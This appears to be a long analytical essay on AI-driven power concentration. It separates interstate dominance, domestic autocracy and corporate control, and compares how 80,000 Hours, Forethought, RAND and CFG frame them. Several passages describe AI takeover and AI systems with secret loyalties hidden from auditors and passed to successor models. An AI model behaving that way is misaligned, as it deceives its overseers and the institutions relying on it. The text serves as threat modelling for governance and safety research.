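# Interstate Dominance, Domestic Autocracy and Corporate Control in Estimates of AI Power Concentration

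## Three different outcomes called power concentration

In writing about AI risk, power concentration means AI giving one or a few actors far more power over everyone else. Researchers, AI companies and governments discuss it alongside dangers such as people using AI to build weapons or losing control of AI systems. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks it among the world's most pressing problems. Some writers also estimate its probability.

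Suppose two people each give a 15% chance of AI power concentration by 2045. One means a country getting so far ahead in AI that no other country can refuse its demands, while the other means a president who automates the army and never leaves office. Although they give the same number, each might consider the other's outcome almost impossible.

Real surveys have the same problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer in several rounds and see how the others answered. Its 272 experts had a single category for "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". One comment in that category described people handing their decisions to the tools of the top two AI companies. Another was about the global south's vulnerability as AI resources gather in the global north. These outcomes would benefit and harm different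 groups.

### What power means

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt this into an actor's ability to "secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others". The word "including" widens Weber's definition slightly, because it also covers an actor that gets its way when nobody resists. This matters for AI because a government that depends on a single supplier may never resist it.

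Both definitions require an actor and others over whom it has power, but the phrase "power concentration" specifies neither. The LessWrong forum post *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* also distinguishes power to do something from power over someone. A company that uses AI to design better drugs can do more than before, but nobody has to obey it as a result. The post treats the two kinds of power as roughly the same in military and political matters, and as more distinct in economic ones. A company's wealth is therefore uncertain evidence of its power over others.

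Concentration is also not catastrophic by itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail.

### Interstate dominance

Interstate dominance means that one country, or a bloc acting as one, can impose its will on the rest of the world's states and their people. The definition does not depend on how the dominant country or bloc governs its own citizens.

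Countries can currently resist domination by another country because they have armies, some have nuclear weapons, and no single economy is larger than all the others combined. The LessWrong post puts the United States at 26% of world output. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, doubts that nuclear deterrence would hold against a country with far stronger AI. He suggests that such a country might find and strike nuclear submarines, or attack the satellites that detect launches. It might also take over other countries through surveillance and propaganda, without any clear moment that called for a nuclear response. He concedes that the deterrent may still work.

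Many writers define the threshold using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage", a technological or other lead "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Because the definition concerns what an actor could do, a country could meet it without using force. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines whether economic growth alone could be enough.

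A lead in the AI market gives a country much less power than this. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) states an aim of "American AI dominance" through innovation, infrastructure, deregulation and technology exports, but countries that buy American AI can still refuse American demands. 80,000 Hours' older profile, *AI-enabled power grabs*, cites Britain, whose early lead in the Industrial Revolution helped it run a global empire. Britain still could not dictate to the other great powers.

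Suppose that in 2038 an elected government controls AI systems that can shut down any foreign power grid and stop any missile. It tells every other country to close its large data centres, and they protest but comply. This would count as interstate dominance, even if the governing party lost an election later that year and handed control of the systems to its opponents.

### Domestic autocracy

Domestic autocracy means that a leader or small group rules a country unchecked, whether after a coup or after the limits on their office gradually eroded. The people who lose power live in the same country, and include judges, legislators and generals as well as ordinary voters.

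Constitutions and elections set formal limits on rulers, and those limits are backed by rulers' need for other people's cooperation. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, lists some of the people rulers depend on: soldiers who follow orders, officials who implement policies and citizens who comply. When enough of them refuse, an order cannot be carried out. Amodei argues that this restrains existing dictatorships too, because they can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will tolerate.

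In a hypothetical small republic, the president has replaced most of the police and civil service with AI systems that obey the president personally. The constitutional court strikes down a decree extending the president's term. Twenty years earlier, interior ministry officials would have had to choose between the court and the president. Because the ministry now consists of a few dozen people and a data centre, the president stays in office, and hardly anything changes abroad.

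Democratic erosion, unlike a coup, may have no clear date. 80,000 Hours describes the line between democratic backsliding and an "executive coup", in which a sitting head of state becomes a dictator, as blurry and political. A workable test is whether the ruler could ignore losing an election or a court case. Heavy surveillance does not by itself meet that test, because authoritarian practices also occur outside authoritarian regimes, as *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) points out. Emergency powers are harder to classify. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) warns that a state's temporary dominance in a crisis can become permanent if no mechanism reverses it afterwards, and observers might recognise the turning point only years later.

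A forecaster also has to decide whether to count existing autocracies that use AI to strengthen their control. By 80,000 Hours' count, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Amodei thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may even be the default outcome within China. A forecaster who counts such cases will give a much higher probability than one who counts only the fall of a democracy.

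### Corporate control

Corporate control means that a company holds power normally reserved for states, or governs through a state that depends on it. Its executives or owners gain power over governments and, through those governments, over citizens.

Companies today answer to courts, regulators and tax authorities, and they compete for customers. They are also small compared with the largest states. 80,000 Hours compares Walmart's revenue of $680 billion with world output of $110 trillion, which gives a share of about 0.6%. Even this overstates Walmart's share, because revenue includes the cost of goods bought from suppliers, while GDP counts only value added. AI companies have other assets, including large data centres, unmatched expertise and daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users. Amodei still ranks them below governments as a threat because they lack a state's legitimacy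 and infrastructure, so much of what they would need to do to build an autocracy would be illegal or highly suspicious.

A company has this kind of control if the government could no longer tax, regulate or replace it even if it wanted to. Outsiders will find this hard to judge, because a government that is afraid to try looks much like one that is satisfied with the company. Rose Hadshar, the Forethought researcher who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, described such a scenario for the United States in an interview with the organization. In it, elections continue, but biased AI systems from big technology companies influence the choice of candidates, and a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy.

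A company could also gain power over a government on a smaller scale, without oligarchs and without anyone breaking the law. In one hypothetical case, a country runs its tax office, benefit payments and air force logistics on one company's AI, and that company also pays most of the country's taxes. When parliament drafts a bill to cap the company's prices, the company replies that it would have to review whether it could keep serving the country, and the bill never reaches a vote.

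A company can have this kind of power in one country and lack it in another. *AI-enabled coups will happen first in developing countries*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of the United Fruit Company, whose landholdings in Guatemala contributed to a power grab there but were legal in the United States.

### How the outcomes come apart

An elected government with a missile shield could dominate the world even though its own voters can still remove it. The president of a small republic can have absolute power over a few million people without having any over neighbouring countries. A company could sell ten times as much AI as all its rivals combined and still pay its taxes and obey court rulings against it, in which case none of the three outcomes would have happened.

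Some people want something close to one of these outcomes as protection against another. Amodei argues that a coalition of the United States and its democratic allies, if it became predominant in powerful AI, could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. The same essay describes a world of rival autocratic blocs that can't overpower each other but can repress their own populations. Much of the world would then live under domestic autocracy without any interstate dominance.

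The outcomes can also occur together. 80,000 Hours stresses that a group that seized one institution would still be far from controlling the world's important decisions, because no single institution makes all of them today. But a group that seized the American or Chinese government might go on to dominate the world if that country also led in AI. The global totalitarian dictatorship that Amodei fears would combine interstate dominance with domestic autocracy.

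### Why AI raises all three concerns

Much of the argument depends on the role of labour. Large undertakings have always needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and 80,000 Hours puts Amazon's workforce at 1.5 million. Workers can quit, strike, leak or refuse, which gives ordinary people some leverage even where they cannot vote. If AI systems can do the work, a small group no longer has to persuade anybody to do it. The most extreme case is an AI-enabled coup, in which AI systems replace the human supporters normally needed to seize state power.

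AI would also turn wealth into labour, and labour back into wealth, much faster than happens now. A billionaire who wants more staff today has to find people with the right skills who are willing to do the job, and organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size. With AI, as Hadshar explained to 80,000 Hours, the same billionaire could pay for more computing power and run more copies of the AI.

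The other driver is a lead in AI itself. A frontier developer is an organisation able to build the most capable AI systems of its time. Once those systems can do AI research, they may help build better systems, which do better research in turn. The resulting rapid progress is called an intelligence explosion. A rival that starts this process a few months later could end up far behind. Whether a country or a company benefits depends on who controls the developer.

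The LessWrong post argues that automation is the main cause of power concentration, that a research lead amplifies its effect, and that automation would shift power even in a world with several AI powers. This argument fits domestic autocracy best, because a ruler only has to overpower people within the country. Interstate dominance depends more on one country getting far ahead of the others, and a company's escape from the state that regulates it also depends more on a large lead.

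There are doubts about both drivers. An intelligence explosion might stall, and commercial competition might keep strong AI in many hands. Hadshar would expect only moderate concentration if AI stayed at its current level. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who conducted the interview for 80,000 Hours, objected that democracies already give the vote to people who are retired or out of work, so political rights cannot rest on economic usefulness alone. Hadshar agreed that ideals matter but did not trust them to last, since only a minority of the world lives in democracies and AI could change what people believe very quickly. If ideals and institutions can protect political rights independently of economic usefulness, automation could make most people economically unnecessary and still leave them with a say in how their country is run.

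### How AI takeover differs

In all three outcomes, people hold the power and the AI systems do what those people intend. An AI takeover is a separate event in which AI systems take power and use it for their own goals. Anthropic counts a global takeover among the worst catastrophes it can imagine, whether it is carried out by AIs whose goals run contrary to humanity's or by a group of humans, including Anthropic's own employees.

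Tom Davidson, a Forethought researcher quoted in the LessWrong post, compares two similar scenarios in which humanity develops superhuman AI. In one, the AI is misaligned, meaning that it does not reliably pursue the goals its makers or users want, and it seizes power for itself. In the other, a small group controls the AI, and it seizes power for them. Evidence that AI could overpower an army therefore raises the probability of both. Evidence that AI obeys its operators lowers the probability of the first, but an obedient AI is also a better tool for a would-be dictator. 80,000 Hours notes that, conversely, people who fear their AI might turn on them have a reason not to attempt a power grab with it.

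Some cases fall between human and AI power, such as a dictator who cannot check anything that the regime's AI advisers report. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* therefore treats human and AI power as two ends of a spectrum. It also suggests that power could pass from humans to a large number of AI systems without becoming concentrated. Someone whose 15% estimate includes AI takeover is counting a fourth event, and some versions of that event would not concentrate power at all.

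## How published frameworks group or separate the three outcomes

Few published frameworks divide power concentration into interstate dominance, domestic autocracy and corporate control. Most sort cases by how someone gains power, or by what kind of power they gain, and either approach can put a country, a president and a company in the same category. The choice of framework affects probability estimates, because an event can count as power concentration under one definition and fall well short of another.

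### From power grabs to extreme power concentration

80,000 Hours started with the narrower subject of AI-enabled power grabs. Its older profile draws mostly on a research paper about AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, and it lists three pathways:

- **AI developers seize control.** People inside a company build AI systems that stay secretly loyal to them after governments and armies adopt them, or gather enough wealth and capability in-house to overpower other institutions.
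- **Military coups.** Someone secures the loyalty of a country's military AI. This could be one of its own commanders or a hostile foreign government.
- **Autocratisation.** Political leaders, elected or not, use AI to undermine their challengers, for instance through surveillance and policing.

This list comes fairly close to separating the outcomes, because a different kind of person takes power in each pathway. Military coups and autocratisation usually lead to domestic autocracy. A seizure of power by AI developers could lead to corporate control, or to a domestic autocracy run by former executives. Interstate dominance has no pathway of its own, so the list would not include a country that outgrew all the others while its government still answered to voters.

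The newer profile, on extreme power concentration, covers much more. 80,000 Hours now worries that a tiny group could come to control "all of the important decisions about the future". This could happen through power grabs, or through economic forces if an actor became rich enough to sway or bypass existing institutions. A third route is epistemic interference, which erodes most people's ability to understand what is happening and act together in their own interests. It might come from secrecy, biased AI advisers, personalised lobbying, or events moving too fast to follow.

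The experts 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about which of these matters most. 80,000 Hours doubts that epistemic interference would be enough by itself and worries most about combinations. For example, a group that took over a government could steer money and information towards itself, and the money would make the next power grab easier.

Under this definition, even a successful coup in the most powerful country would not yet count as power concentration, because no single institution would make all the important decisions. A coup could be a step towards concentration, or the last step if one country or company already had most of the world's power and a small group seized control of it.

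The same condition applies to economic growth. 80,000 Hours thinks economic forces could give "one country or company" much more political power than everyone else combined. A handful of people would then make the important decisions only if that country or company was already highly centralised or a small group later took it over. A democracy that dominated the world would therefore not qualify as long as power inside it remained dispersed.

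The newer profile also has a fictional scenario in which the outcomes merge. In 2029 an American company called Apex AI automates AI research. The government fears China and puts all American AI development under a nine-seat council. Apex gets three of the seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes blocking a merger between Apex and a rival, the council's economic models predict collapse and the proposal fails. By 2035 the American economy has tripled, other countries have stagnated, and the executives could dictate terms to foreign governments.

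This scenario looks like corporate control by about 2032 and interstate dominance by 2035. It is harder to say whether it ever becomes domestic autocracy, because nobody cancels an election, but the executives could take over the council whenever they liked. Anyone who estimates the probability of power concentration with this scenario in mind is estimating the chance that at least two of the outcomes happen together.

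80,000 Hours acknowledges one reason to treat power grabs by companies and by governments separately. Stricter government oversight of AI companies might make a power grab harder for a company and easier for officials. A forecaster with a single category for both would not know whether to raise or lower the estimate after news of stricter oversight.

### A test in three parts

Stead and Hobbs count a case as extreme AI-driven power concentration only if it meets three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power. They must use it to "severely disempower a majority of people". The disempowerment must then become entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

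Acquisition can happen through better software, whether a lead builds up gradually, an intelligence explosion creates one quickly, or someone hacks AI systems already in use. It can also happen through hardware. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Some actors would gain more than others from the same AI. For example, a government with a large security service can use AI for repression in ways its citizens cannot match.

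The market figures are evidence only for the first condition, because three companies can own most of the world's AI computing capacity without severely disempowering anyone.

For the second condition, Stead and Hobbs distinguish political, economic, military and epistemic disempowerment. Their examples include coups, corporate capture of governance bodies, one country's economy far outgrowing the rest, and a military lead that neutralises other countries' deterrents. All three outcomes can therefore meet this condition, so meeting it does not show which outcome has occurred.

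They describe five ways in which disempowerment could become entrenched:

- Leaders no longer need a ruling coalition, such as generals and senior officials in a state or a board and senior executives in a company.
- Ordinary people lose their leverage because nobody needs their labour or military service.
- A lead in AI reinforces itself until rival countries or companies can no longer mount a challenge.
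- AI systems preserve a leader's values after the leader dies.
- A society comes to depend on AI systems that it cannot do without.

The definition leaves open whose majority counts. Stead and Hobbs introduce their subject as a risk of "global disempowerment of the majority of people", which suggests a majority of humanity. If so, no autocracy confined to one country could qualify, because even China and India together have only a little over a third of the world's population. But their examples include coups and democratic backsliding, which normally disempower the people of one country. If a national majority is enough, a dictator ruling 40 million people could qualify. A forecaster using the national reading could reasonably give a much higher probability than one using the global reading, even if they agreed about everything else.

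### Sorting by intention and by kind of power

In *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, Hadshar tried another way of dividing the subject, using a two-by-two grid. One axis is whether humans or AI systems end up with concentrated power, and the other is whether someone sought that power or it emerged without anyone planning it.

A commenter objected that every system that survives has to seek power, and suggested that the second axis was really about time. Hadshar replied with two examples. In the first, a group of politicians follows a ten-year plan to turn their democracy into a dictatorship and then seizes power over the rest of the world. She placed this near the power-seeking end, however slowly it happens. In the second, AI that is extraordinarily good at persuasion arrives before any defence against it, and competitors all deploy it because they cannot agree to hold back.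 She placed this near the emergent end, even if it takes only a few months. She conceded that the distinction was messy and that a better concept might exist.

All three outcomes fall on the human side of the grid, and each could be planned or unplanned, which is the distinction on the second axis. A country might plan to dominate the world or might come to dominate it by growing faster than everyone else. A ruler might stage a coup or keep emergency powers that nobody had meant to be permanent. A company might scheme against regulators or become impossible to replace. Two people could therefore agree that power will emerge unplanned in human hands and still disagree about who will lose it.

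Hadshar drew the grid because some people seemed to use "power concentration" for most of AI risk, including AI takeover. She would prefer finer categories to putting everything "into one container". The newer 80,000 Hours profile is finer in one respect, since it covers only power held by humans. It excludes AI takeover and versions of gradual disempowerment in which humans lose influence bit by bit and AI systems end up with the power. But it still treats a country and a company as variants of the same case.

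Her notes also discuss the researcher Nora Ammann's view that power concentrates mainly when existing checks and balances are undermined. Hadshar lists formal checks such as laws and elections, the spread of money and military force among many actors, and softer checks such as access to information. Losing one check makes the others easier to lose. This approach can separate the outcomes better than the grid does, because different checks restrain different actors. Elections restrain a president but not a foreign power, which has more to fear from other countries' armies. A court can restrain a company only while the state is strong enough to enforce the ruling.

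A map of the subject published in August 2026 instead sorts by kind of power, using the sociologist Michael Mann's four sources, which are ideological, economic, military and political. People can convert one kind into another, as when a business owner funds a politician, but the four are often surprisingly independent. For example, a powerful FBI official may have no way of becoming rich or famous.

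AI could concentrate each kind of power. Automation would move income from workers, who currently receive about 55% of GDP, to the owners of capital, whether AI companies, chipmakers or other businesses collected the profits. Drone armies would move military power from soldiers to whoever commands the drones. Ideological power would similarly move away from human persuaders if AI systems outcompeted them. The map puts political power at the end of the chain because the other three tend to convert into it.

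The map separates effects within states from effects between states. Within a state, workers' bargaining power may help sustain democracy. Between states, wealth gives the United States influence far beyond its 4.2% share of the world's population. This distinction is close to the one between domestic autocracy and interstate dominance, but it is secondary, appearing inside the economic and military branches. Companies appear mainly as owners of capital. The map can be used to explain how a company became rich, but it has no category for a company that governs.

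### Two sets of scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, published five scenarios in 2025, each with two endings. CFG's *The future of AI* arranges them by whether AI-automated research makes progress fast or progress levels off, and by whether a single dominant actor or many competing actors develop the most advanced AI.

That dominant actor need not be a state. One of the nine yes-or-no questions behind CFG's scenarios is whether there is a "clear front-runner", meaning a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors. A private company, a government project and a multilateral consortium would all count. CFG reduced 25 candidate parameters to these nine questions, discarded those of the 512 possible combinations of answers that seemed implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into scenarios.

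Two other questions concern the size of the American lead over China and whether both governments have launched large projects to outpace each other. None of the nine is about how any country is governed. CFG also considered a parameter for decisive strategic advantage, which it defined as AI able to undermine nuclear deterrence, but left it out of the core set because superintelligent AI would probably lead to it anyway. CFG therefore treats the event closest to interstate dominance as a result of technical progress, and its scenarios do not vary that event independently.

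The stories themselves distinguish companies from states more clearly. In the "Big AI" scenario, five American companies dominate the market. In its "Silicon blackmail" ending, a presidential order that claims to apply abroad stops cloud providers from hosting the largest training runs for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Europe loses its main alternative to the five companies. Two of them suspend their European operations, and the other three lobby against EU regulation and hint that they will leave too. The European Commission refuses to yield, American firms start pausing their services, and Europe scrambles to keep essential digital infrastructure running.

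This is at most partial corporate control, because the EU can still regulate the companies if it accepts the consequences. Five companies are involved, and they are rumoured to have divided the market among themselves, so corporate control would not require a single front-runner. Part of the companies' leverage comes from an order from Washington, so their power over Europe is hard to separate from American power there.

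RAND, an American research organisation, has published two sets of scenarios that separate states and firms to different degrees. The four scenarios in the earlier set, *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), differ in who controls AI development: American companies, the US government, Chinese organisations, or a consortium of governments, companies and other institutions. They clearly separate companies from states, but controlling AI development is different from controlling a government. In the scenario led by American companies, the government chooses not to regulate them meaningfully and its relationship with them stays much as it was in 2023, which falls short of corporate control.

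Two years later, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) sorted outcomes mainly by their effect on nations. Its eight scenarios combine answers to two questions. The first is whether one actor or several develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI capable of any intellectual task that humans can perform. The second is whether AGI empowers the United States, empowers its adversaries, disempowers both, or never arrives because development halts. The team revised the scenarios after 26 interviews with experts and chose them for their potential impact rather than their likelihood.

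A country counts as empowered if its relative national power is higher than before AGI. Interstate dominance requires much more. The scenario closest to dominance is "The New '90s", in which American companies build AGI in partnership with the US government, which takes direct control of it. Other countries trail by more than a year, and the United States decides who gets access.

This study treats domestic autocracy mainly as a source of national strength. In its "Authoritarian Advantage" scenario, AGI helps China's rulers monitor dissidents and replace low-skilled workers with loyal machines, while unemployment and unrest weaken the United States. AGI might also give autocrats the honest advice that subordinates are afraid to give. The study classifies the scenario by China's gain in power over the United States, though the scenario could also serve as evidence about domestic autocracy.

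No scenario ends with a company in charge. "The AGI Coup" begins with a few companies dominating the AGI market but ends with an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and determine much of global policy, and the companies lose power along with everyone else. If a company captured the American government and kept the country strong, the case would presumably count as AGI empowering the United States.

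### Four test cases

The table checks four hypothetical cases against the three definitions that allow a yes-or-no answer. In each case, AI makes the event possible.

| Case | Outcome | AI-enabled power grab (80,000 Hours, older profile) | Extreme power concentration (80,000 Hours, newer profile) | Extreme AI-driven power concentration (Stead and Hobbs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A democratic country dominates the world | Interstate dominance | No | Not while power inside the country stays dispersed | Yes, if people abroad are severely disempowered and cannot reverse it |
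| A dictator entrenches rule in a mid-sized country | Domestic autocracy | Yes, as autocratisation | No | Only if a national majority is enough |
| A law-abiding company earns a tenth of world output | None | No | No | No |
| The president of the leading AI country ends elections | Domestic autocracy, if courts and other institutions cannot stop it | Yes, as autocratisation | Not yet | Not until it is entrenched, and then only if a national majority is enough or the disempowerment spreads abroad |

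No case counts under all three definitions. The newer 80,000 Hours definition does not clearly include any of the four cases, although three of them involve interstate dominance or domestic autocracy. The older profile includes two, though a strict reader might exclude one of these, the mid-sized country, because 80,000 Hours was concerned with unprecedented power grabs that threaten the rest of humanity.

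The definitions differ most over whether to count a democratic country that gains power. Stead and Hobbs allow the actor gaining power to be a whole country, including one whose citizens still choose their leaders. 80,000 Hours requires power to be concentrated in a small number of people, so it matters a great deal whether millions of voters still choose the country's leaders.

At today's level of world output, the company would earn about $11 trillion a year, more than the annual output of any country except the United States and China. 80,000 Hours cites the absence of any company earning even 1% of world output as a sign that power is still fairly widely distributed, and this would no longer hold. But if the company paid its taxes and obeyed court rulings, it would meet only the first of Stead and Hobbs's conditions. They might classify it differently if governments came to depend on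 its AI so heavily that it could dictate terms to them. The Delphi study's broader category, which includes unfair distribution of benefits, might cover the company even without that dependence.

The president's actions could eventually meet all three definitions, but at different dates. The power grab happens when elections end. Entrenchment might take several more years, and the president might need longer still to turn the country's lead in AI into control over the rest of the world. If elections ended in 2043, a forecast with a 2045 deadline could be right under the older 80,000 Hours profile and wrong under the newer one.

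The scenario studies would sort the four cases differently again. Pavel and colleagues would record the president's decision only if it changed the country's power relative to its rivals, and they would probably leave out the dictator of a mid-sized country. For CFG, the company's income would not make it a clear front-runner unless its AI was also at least a year ahead.

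## What makes each outcome more or less likely

A country, a president and a company gain power in different ways, so a single change, such as stricter government oversight of AI companies, can make one outcome more likely and another less likely. Few of the factors that writers discuss affect the probability of all three outcomes in the same way.

### When one country can dominate the others

Interstate dominance requires a lead that other countries cannot close or offset by threatening force. The United States and China currently lead in different inputs to AI. American companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity. But according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*, around 37% of the top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. China also generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, as computer scientist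 Boaz Barak notes in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026).

Electricity and factories would matter more if AI-driven growth spread from software to industry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) suggests that authoritarian countries might then grow faster, because they can reinvest more of their output and ignore environmental rules.

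A lead in AI could also become a much larger lead in wealth. Economies today grow roughly exponentially, so if two of them both grow at 3% a year, the larger one stays the same number of times larger. Advanced AI could change this, because the robots and computers an economy built would produce more output, which would pay for more of them. Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the world illustrates this with a formula:

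Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times the economy's current size, so larger economies grow faster. Suppose one country starts with 60% of world output and grows at 6% a year, while the rest of the world starts with 40% and grows at 4%. Under the formula, the country has 69% of world output after ten years, 86% after fifteen and 98% after sixteen and a half. The formula gives the country infinite output two months later, so physical limits would have to slow real growth before then.

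A head start matters even if every country follows the same path. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of two economies that grow as e^(t²), with one a single period ahead. The leading economy is about 20 times larger at t = 1 and about 150 times larger at t = 2. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this to cyclists reaching a downhill stretch, where a fixed gap in time becomes a growing gap in distance.

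Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much. There are also objections that apply even if it does.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States has about a quarter of world output. If the countries with the other three quarters traded with each other and had the same technology, they would grow faster as a bloc than the United States could alone. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. The United States and its allies together already have that much. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the share of the United States alone to about 70%. A 25% share cannot itself rise eightfold, but if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's,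 from one third to eight thirds, the American share would be about 73%.

Another objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries, including ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country that had more than half of world output would still have more than half, and an economy doubling every year would soon recover. The country could also withdraw from trade gradually. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, an interview with a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, discusses how Europe, Japan and South Korea could use their control of scarce machinery and production skills as leverage. The United States would still have more leverage, and it would have a reason to build its own factories to replace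 theirs.

Forethought is most persuaded by the objection that technology spreads. Copying is easier than inventing, which helped Japan and China grow quickly in the twentieth century. Suppose American companies have the best AI and German companies have factories and skilled workers. The American companies would compete to sell their services in Germany, and much of the new technology, including robots that build more robots, would end up there. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made the United States richer.

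A reader commenting on Forethought's essay argues that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI systems replaced the staff who know a developer's secrets. Even a small country could then outgrow the rest of the world if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The reader's argument addresses theft better than it addresses ordinary sales, which would continue unless somebody stopped them.

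People might also refuse to join a bloc that leaves others behind because of the precedent it would set. If 51 out of 100 equally rich people formed a bloc and left the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. This concern is weaker when a single country pulls ahead, because its government can stop half the economy from breaking away.

Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology spreading. It thinks the most likely version is a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends existing export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader claimed most of the solar system's resources, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth.

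The essay sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain why those countries may lose that option. A country with a truly effective missile defence could launch a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation, so its rivals would have a reason to attack before the defence was ready. Barak also worries that nuclear powers might use their weapons while they still work. Progress on missile defence therefore makes interstate dominance more likely if other countries wait, and war more likely if they decide to attack first.

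### When a ruler can do without other people

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors that could let someone seize power without the cooperation of soldiers and officials. All three require AI much more capable than the systems of early 2025, and the first two also require governments or armies to use it widely.

The first is AI openly loyal to office-holders. Leaders have an interest in AI that obeys them, and it may be hard to say what else the AI should do. When a president and a court disagree about whether an order is lawful, a military AI system needs some rule for choosing between them. During a war or a natural disaster, officials might deploy systems before anyone has settled on a rule. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says current American law might allow military robots that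 simply follow the president's instructions.

The second is secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve an institution but serves a particular person. Leaders of AI companies are the most likely to arrange this, because they control how their systems are made. If the systems helped to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. Davidson and his co-authors thought it would be very difficult to do this without being noticed in 2025, since the deception was crude and the work needed many technical staff. It would be easier for a company whose AI did the company's research and was far ahead of the tools outsiders use to inspect it.

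The third risk factor is exclusive access to the most capable AI. Rising costs, an intelligence explosion or a government merger could leave only a few frontier developers. Within each developer, safety rules might keep powerful models from most employees but not from the chief executive, and AI could replace the researchers who now need access to do their jobs. Someone with exclusive access would get better political and technical advice than anyone trying to stop them. They could also use the AI to create the other two risk factors, for instance by hiding a secret loyalty too well for auditors to find.

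A ruler might not need to automate a whole army. Davidson cites Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that soldiers in a coup mostly try to end up on the winning side. A minority can therefore succeed if everyone else believes it has already won. AI systems that did nothing during a constitutional crisis would also do little to stop the ruler.

Much also depends on how strong the executive already is. Davidson thinks the rulers of China and Russia have already completed at least half of the steps. Even in a democracy, a head of state can take many of these steps openly and claim legal authority for them, whereas a company would have to hide them. Barak adds that American courts and legislators have been much slower than the executive to adapt to AI.

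AI could strengthen the executive without a coup. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. With cheap AI labour, they could enforce every rule against their opponents while ignoring violations by their supporters. Governments that rely on oil revenue tend to be less accountable to their citizens, and Forethought's coup report suggests that tax revenue from AI companies could have the same effect.

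Elections make concentration of power less likely. Barak argues that AI could not impoverish most people for long in a functioning democracy, because voters would make the government respond, and dislike of AI is common in both main American parties. This is a good reason to doubt that economic inequality alone would end democracy, but it applies less to a ruler who uses AI to make elections meaningless before the economic effects arrive.

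### When a state depends on a company

Corporate control depends mainly on how far a company leads its rivals, how much the state relies on it, and whether the state can use force against it.

Rising costs reduce the number of companies that can afford to develop frontier AI, though not necessarily to one. Hadshar and Davidson argue in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that if the revenue from artificial general intelligence is more than double the cost of developing it, two developers can split the market and both profit. An intelligence explosion could still give one developer a large lead. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that a large enough lead would turn the first successful project into a de facto world government, whether it belonged to a company, a country or a coalition.

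In its outgrowth essay, Forethought also examines whether a company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines. The world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. If the company bought $1 trillion worth and had nine months before a rival caught up, its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion after nine doublings. Forethought originally estimated that capital would take about a year to double soon after artificial general intelligence arrived. According to a later note, a company might start from more advanced technology, which would make the scenario more plausible. Forethought still considers it unlikely, partly because the government would have strong reasons to intervene.

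A company can gain power over a government that depends on it, even if the company owns less than half of the world's factories. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply chains and industrial policy, draws on two older arguments about dependence. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that a large country can turn smaller countries' reliance on its trade into political power. Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that market power gives companies the means and the motive to seek political power, which they can use to protect their market position.

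A government may not benefit much from having another supplier available. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how a few companies control computing power, cloud services, data and models, and how public institutions can find it hard to leave them. Suppose a welfare agency has spent eight years adapting its payments to one company's AI. A rival's system is just as good, but moving to it would take three years, and nobody knows whether pensions would arrive on time. The difficulty of switching gives the company more power over the agency than its market share alone would.

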